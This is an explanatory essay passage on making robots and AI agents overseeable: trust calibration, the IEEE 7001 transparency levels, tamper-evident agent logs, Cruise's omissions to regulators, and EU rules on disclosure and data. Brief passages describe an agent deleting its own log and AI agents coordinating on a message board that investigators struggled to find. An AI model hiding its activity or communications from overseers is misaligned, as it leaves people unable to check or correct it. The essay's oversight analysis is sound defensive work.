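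Requests for permission have the same problem, but people seem willing to put up with some. Half of the participants in the coaching study wanted the robot to ask both before and during the session, and nearly all the others wanted it to ask only beforehand. They answered after watching a few short videos and might feel differently after a year of weekly sessions.

Designers can also make it harder to accept an AI's suggestion, for instance by having users write down why it might be wrong before continuing. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that such measures reduce overreliance but demand more effort from users. The extra effort makes sense for a medication schedule but makes little sense for choosing a film.

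### When trust falls

Companies may hesitate to disclose a machine's faults because they expect trust to fall. Whether that is bad depends on how much trust the machine deserved. An owner who overestimated a robot's success rate corrects a mistake by lowering the estimate to the true figure, but one who lowers it far below that figure after seeing a video of a smashed vase trusts the robot too little.

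A drop in overall reliance isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The user in the worked example accepts 85 of the AI's 100 answers, 68 of them right and 17 wrong. After a new warning about errors, the user accepts about 70. The table shows two ways this drop could happen.

| After the warning | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions in yes-or-no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
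| The user becomes warier of everything | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| The user becomes warier of errors | 66 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |

The generally wary user rejects 12 more correct answers to avoid 3 more wrong ones and makes worse decisions than before, while the selectively wary user does better than the AI alone. Mishra and colleagues cite examples of both. Showing people a second AI's conflicting opinion made them rely less on the first AI whether or not it was right, but inconsistencies within a single explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers.

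Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that trust has to adjust when a machine's performance fluctuates. To test whether disclosure helps people adjust their trust, researchers need at least two versions of a machine, one reliable and one not. Good disclosure should raise trust in the reliable version and lower it in the other. The coaching study and the NAO experiment did not vary how trustworthy the robot was, so neither can show whether the higher ratings were more accurate.

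Trust in a company's privacy practices is accurate when it matches what the company does with the data. If a robot vacuum maker tells customers that contractors look at photographs of their homes, some will trust it less. Those who had assumed that nobody looked had based their trust on a false belief, so their lower trust is more accurate.

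## How standards, records and laws make machines open to oversight

A customer who learns that contractors look at photographs of her home may trust her vacuum's maker less, but she doesn't have the power to search the contractors' computers or order the company to stop. A display gives an overseer only information about the machine. Any overseer, from a nurse on a night shift to a government agency, also needs the competence to judge it and the authority and time to act.

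Factory accidents show that people need both to know what is happening and to be able to control the machine. The coworker who reset the robot in December 2024 had control of the panel but did not know that someone was inside the enclosure. In 1984, the men who found their colleague trapped by a stalled Unimate could see what was wrong but struggled to move the arm with the controller they had.

A glass that a robot drops from 90 centimetres reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds, and few people could press a stop button in that time. An owner who wants to prevent breakages therefore has to decide beforehand whether the robot should carry glasses. The robot's past record with glasses is more useful for that decision than a live view of its hand.

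### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, turns the need for information into requirements that a tester can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a machine's behaviour and meaningful to the person who receives it. It also separates five groups of people:

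- Users need to understand what the machine is doing and why.
- The wider public, including bystanders, need to recognise a machine as a machine and know what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested it.
- Accident investigators need to reconstruct what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings and examine how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

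Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A tester records whether the product has the feature that a level requires. A well-designed product of 2021 would usually meet level 1, while some higher levels depend on unfinished research. The table summarizes the draft's requirements for robots for two of the groups.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records what happens around the robot, for playback after an accident |
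| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus the robot's main decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

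None of the user levels would require a motionless robot to show its owner whether its microphones are on. Requirements of that kind are in the levels for the general public. In Winfield and colleagues' example of a hospital vacuum robot, lights and sounds indicate what the robot is doing (level 1), and physical cues show where its sensors are (level 2). It is sensible to put these requirements there, because people such as dinner guests don't have the robot's manual.

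### Assessing a care robot

Suppose a care robot lives with an elderly man, reminds him to take his pills and calls for help if he falls. An assessor using Winfield and colleagues' method would go through the groups one at a time and write down the evidence for each level.

| Group | What the maker provides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A printed manual and an answer to "why did you just do that?" | 1 and 3 |
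| General public | The robot introduces itself as a robot, but nothing shows visitors where its cameras are | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | A safety certificate and a description of the system and its testing | 2 |
| Accident investigators | Video playback and a full log, including decisions and reasons, in the maker's own format | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | A certified quality-management system, but no ethical risk assessment | 1 |

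The robot can skip level 2 for users because the user levels don't build on each other. The investigator levels do, so a log that records the robot's reasons still reaches only level 2 if it isn't in a shared format. The format matters because if only the maker's software can open the log, investigators depend on the company they are investigating.

The most worrying gap is the missing level 4 for users. One of Winfield and colleagues' examples of a question for a care robot is "what would you do if I fell down?", and this man can't ask it. The standard does not require that he be able to, but leaves the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment, which this maker has not done.

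Level 3 is also harder to verify than it looks in the table. A tester can ask the robot why it went to the kitchen and hear a fluent reason, but the standard requires that reason to be honest. If a language model produced it, checking its honesty would take experiments like the ones with planted hints.

A maker can claim compliance by reaching level 1 for a single group, so a robot that comes with only a manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that a claim of compliance alone is misleading, and they want makers to report the level they reach for every group.

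There is little public evidence that companies use the standard. The AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) records that IEEE published it in March 2022 and that it is free to read. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency among other subjects. Neither source gives adoption figures or names a product assessed against the standard, and both of Winfield and colleagues' worked examples are fictional. Companies may use it internally without saying so.

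### What a robot's recorder keeps

Winfield and colleagues base their model for investigating robot accidents on aviation, where flight recorders have helped to make commercial flying very safe, and they consider an equivalent for robots essential. According to the IEEE Standards Association, driverless cars carried simple event recorders whose data showed what had gone wrong but not why, and in many cases companies shared the data only voluntarily.

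The records that explain a decision can take up much less space than video. Video at 4 megabits a second fills 1.8 gigabytes an hour, so a robot with 128 gigabytes set aside could keep about three days from one camera. A text log with ten 200-byte entries a second fills about 0.17 gigabytes a day, so the same space would hold two years of it. A robot could therefore overwrite its video every few days, keep the text longer and save both automatically after a fall or a collision.

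Recording creates a privacy risk. Level 1 for investigators requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, and in a care home those surroundings include people washing and dressing. Winfield and colleagues specify that their vacuum robot's log will contain no personal data, which is plausible for a machine that cleans corridors, but it would be hard to keep personal data out of a care robot's log. Even without video, a list of times and rooms would show how often the elderly man got up at night to use the bathroom.

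The risk depends largely on who can read the log. If the log goes to the maker's server, a missing permission check could expose it to strangers, as happened with the messages from DJI's vacuums. If it stays encrypted on the robot, someone who breaks into the server can't get it, but the only copy could be lost to fire or theft. The maker could also split the decryption key between the family and an independent investigator, so that neither could open the log alone. The family would then have to trust the investigator only after an accident.

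### Logs for AI agents

An AI agent can record its work without a camera, but the log must contain more than the agent's commands to explain an incident.

| Entry | What an investigator can learn | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Whether the agent did what the person asked | Private requests |
| Each command and its result | What the agent changed, and what failed | The contents of files and emails |
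| Each approval | Who allowed a step that nobody could undo | An employee's name and working hours |
| The model's version and settings | Whether an update came before the problem | Commercial information |
| Messages to other agents | Whether several agents worked together | Other people's data |

The last entry is the one that METR's investigators would have needed to find the OpenAI agents' message board.

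An agent that can delete a database can also delete a log stored beside it, so the log should be somewhere the agent can't write to directly. Engineers can make later changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint calculated from its own text and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

*H* is a function whose output, called a fingerprint, changes completely if even one letter of the input changes. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An outsider who holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can then tell that someone has rewritten the log. The method can't reveal events that the software never recorded, and a company that uses it can still withhold the log.

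### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

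The taxi had recorded all of this. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise planned to play the video for the officials and let them see what happened for themselves. Connection problems disrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging. The company's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, left it out too.

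| Authority | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | The cars were unsafe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Cruise had failed to give it full information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Crash reports omitted the dragging | $1.5 million and extra reporting duties |
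| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more than the financial penalties, which came to about $2.1 million. The company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel's review blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. Cruise's admission to the Department of Justice came ten months later. A better recorder would have made no difference, because the recording already showed the dragging. The California department had the authority to suspend the permits from the start but lacked the information, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Regulators could make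 such gaps less likely by requiring companies to submit the complete recording within a day of a serious crash, with a written account of every movement until rescuers arrive, though they would also need staff with time to watch the recordings.

### The high-risk rules Europe has postponed

The European Union's AI Act turns some of the conditions of oversight into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, in the text as amended in July 2026, the provider of such a system must give deployers clear instructions. A provider is usually the company that sells the system, and a deployer is an organisation or professional that uses it. The instructions must cover:

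- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- any features that help to explain its output
- the measures for human oversight
- maintenance, including software updates, and how to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires designs that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an early draft for putting little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities. Article 26 of the final Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to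 support them. Article 26 does not mention time, so a care home could assign one well-trained nurse to oversee 30 robots and argue that it had complied.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, for most systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before that deadline, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. These are the dates as they stand in December 2026:

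| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Equivalent requirements for machinery, under separate legislation | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 50, on telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
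| Article 50's rule on marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units under the old rules, even after 2028, until it changes the design significantly.

It is unclear whether a home robot like NEO would count as high-risk if 1X sold it in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a product is high-risk only if it is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if product law also requires an independent body to assess that product. The Commission expects most smart home appliances to fall outside this category, since a faulty thermostat usually causes only discomfort. A humanoid that can lift 154 pounds could do much more damage.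 But the draft predates the Omnibus, whose preamble states that AI meant only for assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function.

If NEO counts as machinery, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply to it directly. The Omnibus took machinery out of the main high-risk regime and required the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, which will be true only if the new requirements are as strong as the old ones.

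### Being told that a machine is a machine

Article 50 has applied since August 2026 and covers many more products. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems covered. One prominent notice before a person's first interaction is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. Companions and systems for vulnerable people will probably need to repeat the notice.

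Most adults would recognise NEO as a robot at once, and the guidelines accept that visible mechanical parts make a machine's nature more obvious. But they also tell providers to interpret the exception narrowly and to consider children, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities, so 1X would be safer having NEO introduce itself to everyone it meets. A robot vacuum that responds only to cleaning commands probably needs no notice, even if it photographs the hallway, because the guidelines exempt AI that is limited to operating a home appliance.

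The notice only has to disclose that the other party is artificial, and it can leave out microphones, storage and the people who may watch. With a remotely operated robot, the notice could even make things worse, because a visitor who hears "I am an AI" may speak more freely than she would in front of a stranger, even though one of 1X's employees is listening through the robot. Article 50 is meant to stop machines from passing as people, and it does not require disclosure that a person is operating the machine.

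The guidelines go further for AI agents: one that emails a plumber, for example, should disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports its results. Disclosure would help the plumber, but Article 50 does not require the agent to keep a log that the user can check. National authorities enforce most of the article, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

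### The right to a machine's data

The EU's Data Act gives the owner of a connected product a right to the data that its use generates. It has applied since September 12, 2025, with further parts starting in 2026 and 2027 (European Parliament and Council, *Data Act*, 2023). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the right covers raw and pre-processed data, whether personal or not, and from September 12, 2026, designers should build in direct access where relevant and technically feasible. Article 3 requires that, by default, the data be available "easily, securely, free of charge" (quoted in *Access by design and the user data-access and sharing rights*).

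This could be the most useful of these laws for an owner who suspects that NEO was in the bedroom at 3 p.m. A record of the robot's position would settle the question without anyone asking the robot. But the right covers only the data, and not what the company has inferred from it, such as that the household has a new baby. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that the obligations generally do not apply to products from micro and small enterprises, so a robot start-up may be exempt.

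The table shows how these laws would apply to NEO standing still in the living room if 1X sold it in the EU and Articles 13 and 14, or equivalent rules, covered it.

| Hidden fact | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 50 | Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the microphones are on | Perhaps, to a deployer | No | Perhaps afterwards, to the owner |
| What it can do and how often it fails | Yes, to a deployer | No | Only what the owner can work out from the data |
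| What data it has collected | Instructions for using the logs, to a deployer | No | Raw and pre-processed data, to the owner |
| Who else will use the data | No | No | The company's plans for sharing, to the buyer before the contract |
| Whether an employee is steering it | No specific duty | No | Only if the data happen to show it |
| Why it threw the glass away | Features that help to explain its output, to a deployer | No | No |

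A care home that bought NEO would be a deployer, but a family would not, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition. The family might still receive the instructions that Article 13 requires, but these only have to be understandable to deployers. A guest gets the least information. She is entitled to know that NEO is an AI, if that isn't obvious, and under the GDPR she can ask 1X to give her its data about her and say who has received it, though she would first have to suspect that 1X had any.

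No law in the table clearly requires a light that shows when the microphones are on or when someone is steering the robot. These are among the easiest facts for 1X to disclose, since its software already needs to track both.

### Seeing without knowing

*Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the technology and society scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticises the common assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand it and hold someone responsible for it. Many disclosure rules rest on this assumption. The paper describes ten ways it fails, and several apply directly to robots and agents.

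People who can see what a machine or its maker is doing may still have no power to change it. A tester who discovers that contractors shared her photographs can complain, but if nobody has to respond, she may only become more cynical. A company can also hide an important fact by publishing too much, for example by answering a question about one remote session with a million lines of log. Some systems are too complex for even their designers to understand from the code. Systems also change, so the findings of an inspection in March may not apply to the software running in June.

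Disclosure can also hurt people who have little power. A public log of a care robot's work would make the care home more accountable, but it would also expose its residents' private lives. Ananny and Crawford therefore want accountability to cover the whole system of people, companies and machines, not just the algorithm. For NEO, that would include the operators' contracts and training as well as the model that moves its arm.

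They are right that transparency is not enough, but it is still necessary. California's regulators could not act on the dragging until they knew about it, and they suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of finding out. The information was effective because it reached a body that could interpret it and had the authority to stop the cars.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies have two serious reasons to withhold information. A detailed description of a robot's software could help an attacker break in or a competitor copy the product. Winfield and colleagues note that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence against attackers.

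Secrecy is a weak defence on its own. DJI had not published the flaw in the servers for its vacuums, but one owner found it with an AI coding assistant. Well-designed encryption stays secure even when everyone knows the method, as long as the key remains secret, so a company can usually describe how it protects data without making the data easier to steal. Publishing an unrepaired flaw, however, would put every owner at risk, so security researchers commonly give companies time to fix it first.

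The trade-secret objection is strongest for source code, training data and the internal workings of a model, and much weaker for the facts that owners most often lack. A light that shows a robot's microphones are on does not reveal to a competitor how to build the robot. Disclosing the share of chores that remote staff complete might embarrass a company, but it would not help anyone copy the product. The Data Act requires a company to state whether the data contain trade secrets, and who holds them, before a customer signs a contract for a connected service, according to the provisions quoted by DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy.

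An auditor can examine a genuine secret in confidence and publish only the conclusions. EU law gives the bloc's AI Office powers of this kind. The office can appoint independent experts and order a company to preserve records, provide access to an AI system and explain it. A company that gives the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so one that repeated Cruise's omission could pay more than Cruise did. But the office supervises only some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company and those inside very large online platforms. A robot maker that licensed its language model from another company would normally answer to a national authority.

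An audit also depends on what the auditor examines. Suppose that one in every 1,000 remote sessions with a home robot takes place without the owner's approval. An auditor who checks 100 sessions at random has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

chance of finding even one. Software that compared the complete list of sessions with the complete list of approvals would find them all, provided both lists were accurate, and the auditor would not have to watch any video from inside a home. The published report should state which of these checks the auditor made. DJI's certificates, for instance, had given owners no warning of the flaw in its server.
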